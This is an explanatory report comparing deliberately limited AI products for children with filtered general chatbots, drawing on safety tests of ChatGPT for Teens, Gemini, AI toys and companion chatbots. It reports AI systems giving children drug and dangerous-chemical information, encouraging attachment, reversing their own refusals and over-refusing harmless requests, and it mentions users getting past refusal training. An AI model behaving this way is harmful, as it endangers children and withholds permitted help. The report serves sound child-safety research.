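# Deliberately limited AI products for children and other vulnerable users

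## What a limited AI product is and how it differs from a filtered one

A company can offer an AI system to children in two ways. It can release a filtered general model, which is a general-purpose chatbot that keeps its full range of uses but has rules or classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) to block some content. Or it can build a limited product, which deliberately leaves out some functions or abilities to keep its users safe. If a ten-year-old wants to talk about being lonely at school, the filtered chatbot will respond, probably carefully, and refuse if the talk turns to certain subjects. A limited product that sets spelling exercises and accepts answers only as taps on a word list gives the child no way to start that conversation. Developers face the same choice with other vulnerable users, meaning people more likely than the average adult to be harmed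 by a product, but most of the evidence concerns children.

ChatGPT for Teens is a filtered general model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents it as a learning-centred version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. *Lilo* (2026) describes a limited product, in which children rehearse difficult online exchanges by role-play inside a scripted scenario. Its designers decided against letting children bring it their real, ongoing conflicts, which they think would need separate safeguards. Lilo also has a safety layer that intercepts harmful language as it appears, and it runs on a commercial cloud-based language model. A child using Lilo is therefore interacting with much the same sort of model as a child using a general chatbot, but Lilo limits what the child can do with it.

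### Affordances and capabilities

An affordance is something a product lets its user do, such as chat freely, speak aloud or be remembered between sessions. A capability is something the underlying model can do, whether or not the product lets anyone use it.

The perceptual psychologist J. J. Gibson coined "affordance" in the 1970s for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill" (quoted in *Human interaction with the physical world*, a review of research on the idea). A flat surface affords walking to a person, and the surface of a pond affords it to certain spiders. Don Norman brought the word into design, and later thought he had done so carelessly. He writes in *Affordances and Design* that he should have said "perceived affordance", because designers care about what users believe they can do, whereas Gibson's affordances exist whether or not anyone has noticed them.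 Norman's sense is more useful for most software, but Gibson's matters more for safety. If a developer deletes the microphone icon but leaves the voice function working behind a keyboard shortcut, only the perceived affordance is gone, and some child will find the real one.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Not all papers use "capability" and "affordance" in the same way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, counts the model, its instructions and its memory as affordances and keeps "capability" for actions such as running code. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) uses "affordance" for the opportunities open to the AI system, such as an internet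 connection, whereas a developer of children's products thinks first of the opportunities open to the child.

Their distinction between absolute and contextual capabilities is still useful. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any imaginable set of affordances, while contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A chatbot saved on a disk and never loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but no contextual capabilities. Changing the affordances changes only the contextual capabilities, so a product that helps only with long division can be built on a model able to write love letters and discuss drug doses.

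Reachable capabilities, which include anything a system can do by using the tools and inputs available to it, are harder for a designer to handle. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. A text field in a children's product may similarly extend what the product can do. Suppose the product asks for a sentence containing the word "harbour", and the model responds to whatever the child writes. The child can then use the vocabulary exercise for open-ended chat, meaning free conversation on any subject, with no set task or end.

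### Four places for a limit

A ten-year-old might ask how to lose weight fast while using a product that its developer intends only for arithmetic. The developer can handle this request in four places.

A product can be limited through its interface. If a child can answer only by tapping numbers, with no field for free text, the child can't send the model a written request. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, moved in this direction when it replaced open-ended chat for users under 18 with Stories, a branching fiction format.

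If the child can type, instructions and filters may enforce the limit. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages) tells the model to answer only arithmetic questions, and a guard model (a second model that checks messages or replies) blocks some of what the prompt fails to prevent.

The developer can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The examples might be several thousand off-topic questions, each followed by a friendly reply that returns to the current sum. The model then steers back without needing an instruction at the start of each conversation.

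Lastly, a developer can limit the training data. Removing material on dieting before training begins, a step called data filtering, should produce a model that can provide little information on the subject.

Only this last measure targets the capability itself. Refusal training, output filters and classifiers restrict the model's output but, as Roland and colleagues point out, leave the underlying ability intact. Elicitation, a deliberate attempt to bring out a capability the model appears to lack, may therefore succeed. Sharkey and colleagues would say that refusal training changes a system's propensity, its tendency to do one thing rather than another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually declined to write harmful content but wrote it for people who knew how to get around the training.

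A limited product uses some of the same machinery as a filtered general model, including system prompts and guard models, but the two differ in their defaults. A filter blocks what it names and lets the rest through, whereas a limited product has a scope, the set of requests it is meant to answer, and treats everything else as out of scope. For example, "Do not discuss dieting or drugs" is a filter, and "answer arithmetic questions and nothing else" is a limit. Each is a line in a system prompt, and a persistent child may talk the model out of either. Some products will be hard to classify, but that matters less than knowing which affordances a child has actually lost.

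### Two older engineering ideas

Computer security has long favored denying access by default. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a system that grants access explicitly tends to shut someone out, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same difference applies to children. A girl who can't get help with fractions tells her teacher, but she may tell no one if she gets a chatty answer about skipping meals.

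Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An airline's boarding agent may need to print the passenger list, but the airline can withhold that power from its reservation agent, who does not need it. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer things to inspect afterwards. Roland and colleagues apply the idea to AI, proposing that developers supply models with different sets of capabilities according to trust and need. Under this principle, a spelling tutor that can do its job without remembering a child's friendships should not remember them, even if nobody can describe an accident that remembering them would cause. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all misuse a negative requirement. Removing a function makes such a requirement somewhat easier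 to prove, because the designer must show that no threat has been overlooked and now has fewer functions to check.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a request for a file against a list of permitted users, but a request in ordinary language isn't labeled by topic. A word problem about calories, for example, involves both arithmetic and dieting. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and that seems the right way to apply them to language models.

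The other idea comes from industrial safety. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in which he asked whether chemical plants needed their large stocks of flammable and toxic material. Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (2012), written for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, sorts safety measures into four kinds. Inherent measures remove the hazard or greatly shrink it. Passive measures are design features that protect without any device having to act. Active measures, such as controls and sprinklers, must operate when needed, and procedural measures are rules and training. On this scheme a content filter is active, asking parents to look over a child's shoulder is procedural, and leaving out the chat box is inherent. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the American workplace-safety institute, ranks elimination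 first because it prevents any exposure. It adds that elimination may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage and hard to fit to an existing process.

The difference between a limited product and a filtered one matters most for harms that build up slowly. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. One is the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old after months of attachment to a Character.AI persona. They note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. Checking each reply cannot prevent that kind of harm. They want intimate roleplay and companion-style emotional framing off by default for minors. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) similarly attributes three layers of harm to companion chatbots (those designed or used for an ongoing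 personal relationship): missing guardrails, addictive design and disrupted social skills. Better content filters mainly address the missing guardrails. A contribution to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that some systems need categorical limits on their design.

Removal also has a limited reach. The most common specific harm in the incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected was sexualisation, with 316 cases, and the victims had often never used the system involved. Pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates, and no restriction on the girls' own software would have helped them. The counts also come from public reports, which are more likely to cover dramatic events than private and gradual ones, so they are a poor measure of how common dependence on chatbots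 is.

Hendershot also cautions that a change that reduces one hazard can increase another, and that the hazardous property is sometimes the useful one. Petrol, for example, is dangerous because it burns, but it would be useless as a fuel if it didn't. Similarly, a chatbot's willingness to discuss anything at any hour makes it both useful and hazardous.

### The case for a general model

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, bases its argument on chatbots' usefulness to young people, who can turn to one when no trusted adult is available. Many ask chatbots about sexuality or health because they feel unsafe raising those subjects with people they know, and more than half of rural America is short of mental-health professionals. ITIF therefore opposes bans and content restrictions and prefers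 parental controls. It approves of California governor Gavin Newsom's veto of AB 1064, a bill that ITIF says would have banned companion chatbots for under-18s. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) goes further and says that access to safe and trustworthy AI should count as a right. OpenAI sells such access, but that does not make the claim wrong.

A narrow product struggles most with needs that nobody foresaw. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), one parent wanted the chatbot to probe a little and ask what exactly the child was struggling with, and many parents wanted it to refer serious matters to a person. A program that marks arithmetic can include a "talk to an adult" button, but it cannot ask the child a follow-up question.

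Filters are improving as well. *CR4T* (2026) describes one that rewrites a poor reply to a teenager where an ordinary filter would block it, and in its experiments this reduced both unsafe answers and refusals. It treats shutting a conversation down as a harm in itself. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), which examines how child-safety experts judge chatbots, adds that a reply can avoid all prohibited content and still be dismissive or useless to a young person in difficulty. This is a problem for filtered models, whose tests mostly look for prohibited content, and at least as much of a problem for a limited product that answers every off-topic message with the same sentence.

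Developers also have some technical reason to restrict a general model before trying to train a small one from scratch. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) says that narrow systems may be safer, but that the most competent systems in any one domain are now general ones. On an artificial task, its networks learned one narrow skill far more readily when the training also covered simpler related skills. The paper calls the task contrived and notes that self-driving cars work without being trained on large amounts of text.

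A narrow product might also drive children towards unrestricted ones. ITIF says that children often get around bans, and that they can avoid time limits by opening extra accounts or using a parent's. This evidence is about prohibitions, and a mathematics program doesn't stop children from using other AI. But if it is the only AI a school allows, and it keeps refusing a child's requests, the child could still turn to an unrestricted product.

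It is unclear how often that happens. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that for most risks researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. Much of the dispute therefore rests on arguments about how limits help or harm children, and a large part of it seems to depend on what other help the child has. A child with an attentive adult nearby loses little when a function is missing, but a teenager with nobody to ask may lose the one they needed.

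### Who is vulnerable, and for how long

Age, illness, impairment and crisis can each make a user vulnerable. Saha and colleagues class everyone under 18 as at risk, partly because of their stage of development and partly because other people design and control the technology. Jiao and colleagues say more specifically that children are easier to persuade than adults, more likely to act on unsafe advice from a system that presents itself as a tutor or expert, and often bound by terms and settings that someone else accepted. Adults in a mental-health crisis, people with dementia and people with intellectual disabilities may be vulnerable for different reasons, and a restriction that suits a child may not protect them, or may insult them.

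Vulnerability can also change over time. A man in acute crisis may be an ordinary user again within weeks. A woman with early dementia may need few restrictions this year and more the next, and children need fewer as they grow up. Vulnerability depends on the product too. A recently bereaved adult could be at real risk from a companion chatbot but not from a spreadsheet assistant. A limit should therefore come with a way to lift it. Saha and colleagues cite earlier work on online safety which found that restrictive protection undermines young people's autonomy and trust, and this harm presumably grows as they get older.

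### A reading and mathematics helper

Suppose a small developer wants to make a reading and mathematics helper for children aged 9 to 12, for use at home and in class, built on a general model rented from a large AI company. In reading, the child works through a short passage, asks what a word means and answers questions about the text. In mathematics, the child attempts a problem, asks for a hint and finds out which step went wrong. The developer wants the helper to do nothing else, including acting as a friend or advising children about their bodies, their quarrels or the news.

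Children will bring the helper things outside its scope anyway. A passage about a boy whose dog dies will prompt one child to write about her own dog, and another child will want the answers to an entire worksheet. Sooner or later, a child asked for a sentence with the word "afraid" in it will write that she is afraid of her stepfather. This is a disclosure, in which a user tells the product about abuse, self-harm or another danger, and the helper needs a response to it even though it is outside its scope. The developer could avoid most of the design work by instructing a general model that already has a filter for children to act as a tutor. It should test whether that would be safe enough before building anything narrower.

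## Testing whether a filtered general model is safe enough

The developer of the reading and mathematics helper can start with tests that others have run. OpenAI and Google already offer filtered chatbots to minors, and toy makers have put conversational AI into robots and soft toys. Much of the independent evidence on these products comes from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, and its Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media also campaigns for online safety, so it has an interest in the results, as OpenAI does when it tests its own models.

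### What ChatGPT for Teens keeps

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. It is a mode of the ordinary app, not a separate product like YouTube Kids (Torney and Radesky, 2026, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). The mode starts automatically when users give an age in that range, or when OpenAI's age prediction (an estimate based on how someone uses the account) puts them under 18.

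The switch removes very little. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes the product as "the same capable ChatGPT". Teenagers can still have open-ended chats, speak aloud, make images and use memory between sessions. Eligible American teenagers can also connect their medical records. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists a few limits: teenagers see no advertisements, OpenAI's Atlas browser hides explicit links in search results, and its Sora video app has infinite scroll off by default.

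Most of the new features concern schoolwork. Study Mode asks guiding questions where ordinary ChatGPT would give the answer, and a homework reminder directs teenagers to Study Mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut. OpenAI also added quizzes, suggestions to take a break and a warning before a teenager uploads a private image.

The main restrictions are on what the model may say. They come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, to which OpenAI added under-18 principles in December 2025. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI commits to putting teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, and to treating them without condescension but not as adults. The model must take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.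 The version OpenAI described in August 2026 goes further on relationships. The model must avoid talking romantically, must not encourage teenagers to rely on it for emotional support, and must never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings.

Teenagers can still turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings. Torney and Radesky see a tension here, since a warm voice may affect a teenager whatever the model says about its own nature. Rules about wording only partly govern the relationship, because the teenager can come back every night to a friendly voice that remembers the last conversation.

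Parents can change more than the model's wording, but only after linking their account to the teenager's. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Setting | What it governs | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra safeguards against graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Improve the model | Use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models | On |
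| Saved memories | Use of remembered details to personalise replies | On where available, with some regional exceptions |
| Health | Connection to health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Internet access for code that ChatGPT Work runs | On |
| Cloud browser | Visits to public websites by ChatGPT Work | On |
| Voice Mode | Spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Creating and editing images | On |
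| Study mode | Whether new chats start in Study Mode | Off |
| Study hours | Scheduled times for starting in Study Mode | Off |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

If a parent links the accounts and changes nothing, almost everything stays on. Turning off memory, voice and images makes the account somewhat more like a limited product, but no setting removes open-ended chat except quiet hours, which block ChatGPT altogether.

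OpenAI also alerts linked parents when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or possible disordered eating, or when it deactivates the teen's account over conversations about violence. The alert describes the type of concern but doesn't include the conversation. The parent and teen must both agree to link their accounts, and either can unlink at any time, though the parent then gets a notice. In ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), Ann O'Leary, a vice-president at OpenAI, says the company wants the product to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". A fair test should therefore focus on the default settings, especially since many families never adopt parental controls.

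### OpenAI's scores and the outside tests

OpenAI reports some of its safety tests in system cards, which it publishes with new models. *GPT-5.6* (2026) was the first system card to include dedicated under-18 tests, and it came out twelve days before ChatGPT for Teens. The testers used some of the hardest examples they could derive from real conversations, including adversarial ones, and scored how well the answers kept to the standards for teenagers. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. Sol and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6, and Luna is the smaller of the two.

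| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

On these hard cases, Sol still fell short of the standard in roughly one eating-disorder answer in five. OpenAI warns against treating such figures as the failure rate in ordinary use, which should be much lower, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty. OpenAI also says it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, so the apparent improvement may be due to chance. The eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, which would be significant on a standard test if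 each sample had more than about fifty conversations, so the set of eating-disorder cases may be quite small.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the next model, Astra, outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods, where Sol had been weakest. OpenAI had built the under-18 rules into post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Astra's higher scores are a reason not to treat the August scores as the limit of what filtering can achieve.

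Outside testers judged the product much more harshly. Staff at the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and their *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some had become worse with the new mode. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that teenagers should not use the product for now (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

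The most serious failure was in the parental alerts. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Geoffrey Fowler, a member of the team, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that one tester, posing as a 13-year-old who had cut herself before, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. Another spent 30 minutes in a conversation that included an intention to plan a suicide. Even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder triggered no alert. Fowler adds that the protections meant to stop the chatbot from doing children's homework for them also failed.

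The accounts were new, which may explain part of this result. OpenAI tells parents that alerts may not start working until a few hours after accounts are linked, and that people review self-harm and eating concerns first. A tester who linked two accounts and started typing at once could have run into that delay. The delay would be a poor excuse, since a worried parent may link accounts on the day a child is in danger. But a start-up delay and a failure to recognise the danger need different fixes, so it matters which one caused the result.

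OpenAI's good scores on self-harm are compatible with the missing alerts because the system card measures only the model's replies. For a parent to be alerted, software has to notice the conversation, a reviewer has to judge it serious, and a message has to reach the parent. A developer who rents a model gets the model's replies but has to build most of the alert system, so a high score in the model maker's system card covers only some of what the reading helper needs.

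### Gemini for under-13s and the loss of memory

Google's Gemini for under-13s is a closer comparison than ChatGPT for Teens, which serves older children than the helper does. Parents turn it on through Family Link, Google's system for supervising a child's account, and children can use it for homework, creative projects and general questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini Under 13* says it appears to be the adult version with some extra safety features.

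The reviewers used child test accounts and easily found unsafe material without trying to trick the chatbot. It explained mature sexual content in detail, told supposed children how to get marijuana, ecstasy, LSD and Adderall (a prescription stimulant), and produced frightening material about serial killers and war crimes. The filter was also too strict, since the chatbot refused to say where to get caffeine and would not write a story about a monster chasing a girl. Sometimes it reversed its own refusals. After declining to describe a fatal injury graphically, it suggested focusing on sensory details, and when the tester agreed, it wrote the kind of description it had just refused.

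Google had limited this product in one respect by giving it no memory of past conversations. That protects children's privacy, and a designer who worries about attachment might want the same limit. But the chatbot also did not appear to use the child's age, although Google has it from the supervised account. A five-year-old and a twelve-year-old got the same answers. The average reading level was between tenth and eleventh grade in American schools (about ages 15 to 17), and only a quarter of the outputs fell below eighth-grade level. A child could ask for simpler language, but had to ask again in the next chat.

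The gap was more dangerous within a single conversation. After a user talked about self-harm, the chatbot shared information about household chemicals and medicines that could be dangerous. The Youth AI Safety Institute attributes this to the chatbot forgetting the earlier message. That may not be the whole explanation, because the reviewers also found that the chatbot kept following a request for simpler language until the end of the conversation. The model may have had the earlier message available but failed to connect it with the later question.

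A filter needs some of the information that a memory limit takes away. Instead of limiting memory, OpenAI has added a safeguard called safety context, which it says combines warning signs from several conversations. A children's product could remember only selected information. The reading helper could store the child's school year and a note that an earlier message had raised a safety concern, without ever greeting her by asking about her best friend.

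Some of Gemini's limits worked well. It told children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend, and it refused to play a character. But it still gave mental-health advice and emotional support, so a child could have much the same conversation with it as with a companion chatbot.

### Products that only look narrow

AI toys can give replies that are inappropriate for children, even though they look like limited products. They are bears or small robots sold for children, and they may have no screen. For Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), researchers tested three popular toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, on accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They spoke to the toys, both asking set questions and playing freely. Using a rubric for age-appropriateness, they rated 27% of the outputs as inappropriate for children. The problems included self-harm, drugs, unsafe roleplay and risky advice.

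A tester using an eight-year-old's account told the Miko 3 toy that he liked jumping off his bunk bed and asked what else he could jump from. The toy's suggestions included the roof and a window, with a reminder to be safe. Bondu explained to a supposed six-year-old where "420", a slang term for cannabis, comes from. The answer was accurate, and a filter that looked only for false or hostile content would have let it through.

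Bondu's handling of self-harm was more mixed. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old made several statements about hurting herself, the toy responded appropriately and flagged the exchange for parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals, asked further questions to keep the conversation going and flagged nothing. The soft toy's failure closely resembles that of Google's Gemini chatbot.

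Common Sense Media attributes these gaps to using models trained on adult internet content and adding child safety layers afterwards. The toys kept almost all the features that make a general chatbot hard to control. Their makers designed them for children but still let a child talk to them freely about anything, and the toys presented themselves as friends. Miko 3 reciprocated a tester's crush, and Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a supposed six-year-old stopped answering. If anything, the makers added to these features by giving the toys a persona and a voice, which ordinary chatbots can do without.

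The testers behind the 27% figure raised sensitive subjects on purpose, so ordinary play would presumably produce far fewer bad replies. Common Sense Media compares the figure with a poll in which 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the real rate is much higher. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because the test measured the share of replies that were bad and the poll measured the share of parents who noticed at least one inappropriate remark. A third of the parents in the poll said they were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, which suggests that parents' reports miss many such remarks.

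Comparing companion chatbots with general assistants is a more direct way to check whether a product built for one purpose is safer. Ryan Brewster of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and colleagues did this in a research letter in JAMA Network Open in October 2025. They role-played teenagers in crisis, using case studies from medical education. The three scenarios involved suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use (Scimex, *Popular chatbots aren't ready to support teens in crisis*). They collected 75 conversations from 25 chatbots, 15 of them companion platforms (HealthDay, *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*, 2025).

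The companions did worse than the general assistants on all five measures: appropriateness, empathy, understandability, referral to resources, and recognising when a teenager needed a human professional. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that the general assistants also failed to refer the user to a suitable resource, such as a helpline, in about a quarter of conversations. All the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the fifteen companions (46.7%). Only nine of the 25 chatbots had any procedure for verifying age.

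With ten general assistants and three scenarios, a quarter of the conversations is only seven or eight. The researchers also had no clinicians to compare the chatbots with, and Brewster cautions against general statements about quality. The direction of the result is still informative, because one might have expected a companion, designed for emotional conversation, to be better at noticing distress.

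The study shows that a developer can't infer safety from a product's stated purpose. A general model with a system prompt to act as a cheerful reading buddy is closer to Miko 3 than to a spelling exercise with a word list. The study doesn't count against limited products as such, because companion chatbots have a specialised purpose but almost no limit on their scope, and none of the products tested deliberately refused open-ended chat.

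### Why long conversations are harder

Many of the worst failures above took more than one message to appear. In the earlier assessment of ChatGPT, before the teen mode existed, Common Sense Media concluded that the chatbot "becomes less safe during extended conversations". Common Sense Media (2025) examined how several general chatbots handled teenagers' mental health and found that they responded better to explicit suicide prompts than to smaller signs of a developing crisis, which the testers called missed breadcrumbs. The models tended to pursue a side issue, or to offer a medical explanation and continue with general advice.

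Part of the problem is that signs of danger can be spread across several messages. Suppose a girl using the mathematics helper asks for help with a word problem about calories. A few minutes later she asks what percentage of 1,800 is 600, and later still how many days it would take to lose five kilos at a given rate. Each message is arithmetic, so a guard model that reads one message at a time has no strong reason to block any of them, even though together they may be signs of disordered eating. A guard model that reads the whole conversation is more likely to catch this, but it has to pick out three relevant messages among perhaps a hundred about fractions.

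The conversation also becomes part of the model's input. As the conversation grows, the system prompt makes up a smaller share of that input, and the earlier friendly replies become a pattern to continue. That probably helps explain why models drift, although none of the product tests described here isolates the cause.

OpenAI uses simulated users to test how well its safeguards hold up over long exchanges. In an ordinary test, the conversation is fixed in advance and only the model's last answer is graded. In what OpenAI calls dynamic benchmarks, a simulated user responds to whatever the model says, and graders check every reply. The scores are the share of replies that comply with policy. They cover users in general, not only teenagers, but they are the best published series on how one company's safeguards perform in such exchanges.

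On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816 and the first GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.839. Updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised its score to 0.852 in May and 0.967 in June. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it in August and scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments with the new model, and that it is investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results.

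A per-reply score can also overstate how safe whole conversations are. If each reply complied with probability 0.901, independently of the others, the chance that all ten replies in a conversation complied would be 0.901 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At June's 0.967, it would be about 71%. Real failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true proportion of conversations with no failures is probably higher. But a developer who wants to know whether children get through whole sessions safely should measure the proportion of sessions with no failures.

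### What the developer can conclude from a test

A single bad answer, such as Miko 3's suggestion of a roof, proves that a failure is possible. It doesn't show how many children have had such an answer. Testers try to provoke failures, and the company usually holds the logs that would show how often they happen. OpenAI's hard cases and Common Sense Media's prompts don't measure that frequency either, although the two organisations draw opposite conclusions from them.

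A test that finds no failures gives only limited assurance that a product is safe. If a product fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a developer that runs 300 conversations without a failure can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. At 10,000 conversations a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 failures a week. The assurance also holds only if the test conversations resemble what children really type, and adults posing as children are an imperfect substitute.

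The percentage of replies judged "inappropriate" also depends a good deal on who is judging. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked a second parent to re-rate answers to 30 prompts that a first parent had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The two agreed 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.525, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts mostly concerned people trying to exploit children, and parents might agree more, or less, about a robot's remarks on bunk beds.

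CAREBench is only partly suited to testing a children's product. Its 500 prompts cover twelve kinds of risk, but the child is the user in only four: treating the AI as a person, depending on it emotionally, using it as a therapist, and talking to it during serious mental illness. The other eight concern people using AI against children. The published failure rates for seven leading models, from 2% to 58%, combine all twelve, so the helper's developer cannot tell from them how those models respond to a child. The developer could run the four relevant groups separately. A clinical psychologist reviewed prompts in the clinical categories and rated 73% of them very realistic, which is more checking than a small company could easily arrange.

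Test results also go out of date. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to produce detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury, according to ABC News. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for teenagers, and the scores for eating disorders and dangerous activities have risen with each of its two latest models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score for replies to users who intended to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between August and October 2025. Independent testing has also confirmed that ChatGPT refuses explicit sexual roleplay. Google may likewise have fixed some of the problems that the institute's reviewers found in Gemini.

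Other failures have persisted despite attempts to fix them. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses, including delays before the controls took effect. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) rightly says that this test cannot show how the current product performs. But OpenAI still warns parents that changes may not apply immediately, and eleven months later other testers waited for alerts that did not arrive. Fixes may also weaken when a new model is introduced, as seems to have happened when the self-harm score fell in August. A developer who rents a general model takes on that risk with each update and would have to repeat their tests each time.

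This evidence doesn't clearly show that a filtered general model is safe enough for a nine-year-old working alone, though the approach may still work and has improved quickly. The failures in these tests repeatedly involved drugs, companionship and advice about self-harm, and none involved help with fractions or reading passages. That is partly because testers asked about those riskier topics, but the developer still has reason to consider whether its product should allow such conversations at all.

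The developer still needs to run its own test on the rented model with its own system prompt, and it should decide what counts as failing before it sees any answers. The test should check the reading level and include ordinary lessons, to catch a filter that refuses a story about a dead dog. Above all, the developer should try the disclosure about the stepfather both as the child's first message and forty messages into a vocabulary exercise, after the model has been praising her spelling for half an hour.

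## Tracing harm to particular features

Removing a feature makes a product safer only if the feature was causing harm. The tests described so far show that chatbots fail, but seldom show which part of the product is responsible. When researchers posed as teenagers in crisis, companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. But companions differ from assistants in their persona, underlying model, maker's policies and the users they attract. A designer who removed the persona because of that result might leave the cause of the harm in place.

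The most direct way to find out whether a feature causes harm is a randomised trial. Researchers change one feature of a chatbot and randomly assign people to the original or the changed version. The groups start out alike on average, so a difference at the end comes from the feature or from luck. But trials are short and most enrol adults, so researchers also study how people use chatbots in ordinary life and read the conversations of people who came to harm.

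### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 adults over 28 days. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person to one of three modes: text only, a voice with a reserved, professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging one. They also gave some people a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, gave others a practical one, such as budgeting, and let the rest talk about anything. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people.

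Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) summarise the first results, released in March 2025, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, the researchers found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use in both voice groups than in the text group. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use. A developer could have concluded from these results that voice was fairly safe and open-ended chat was a risk.

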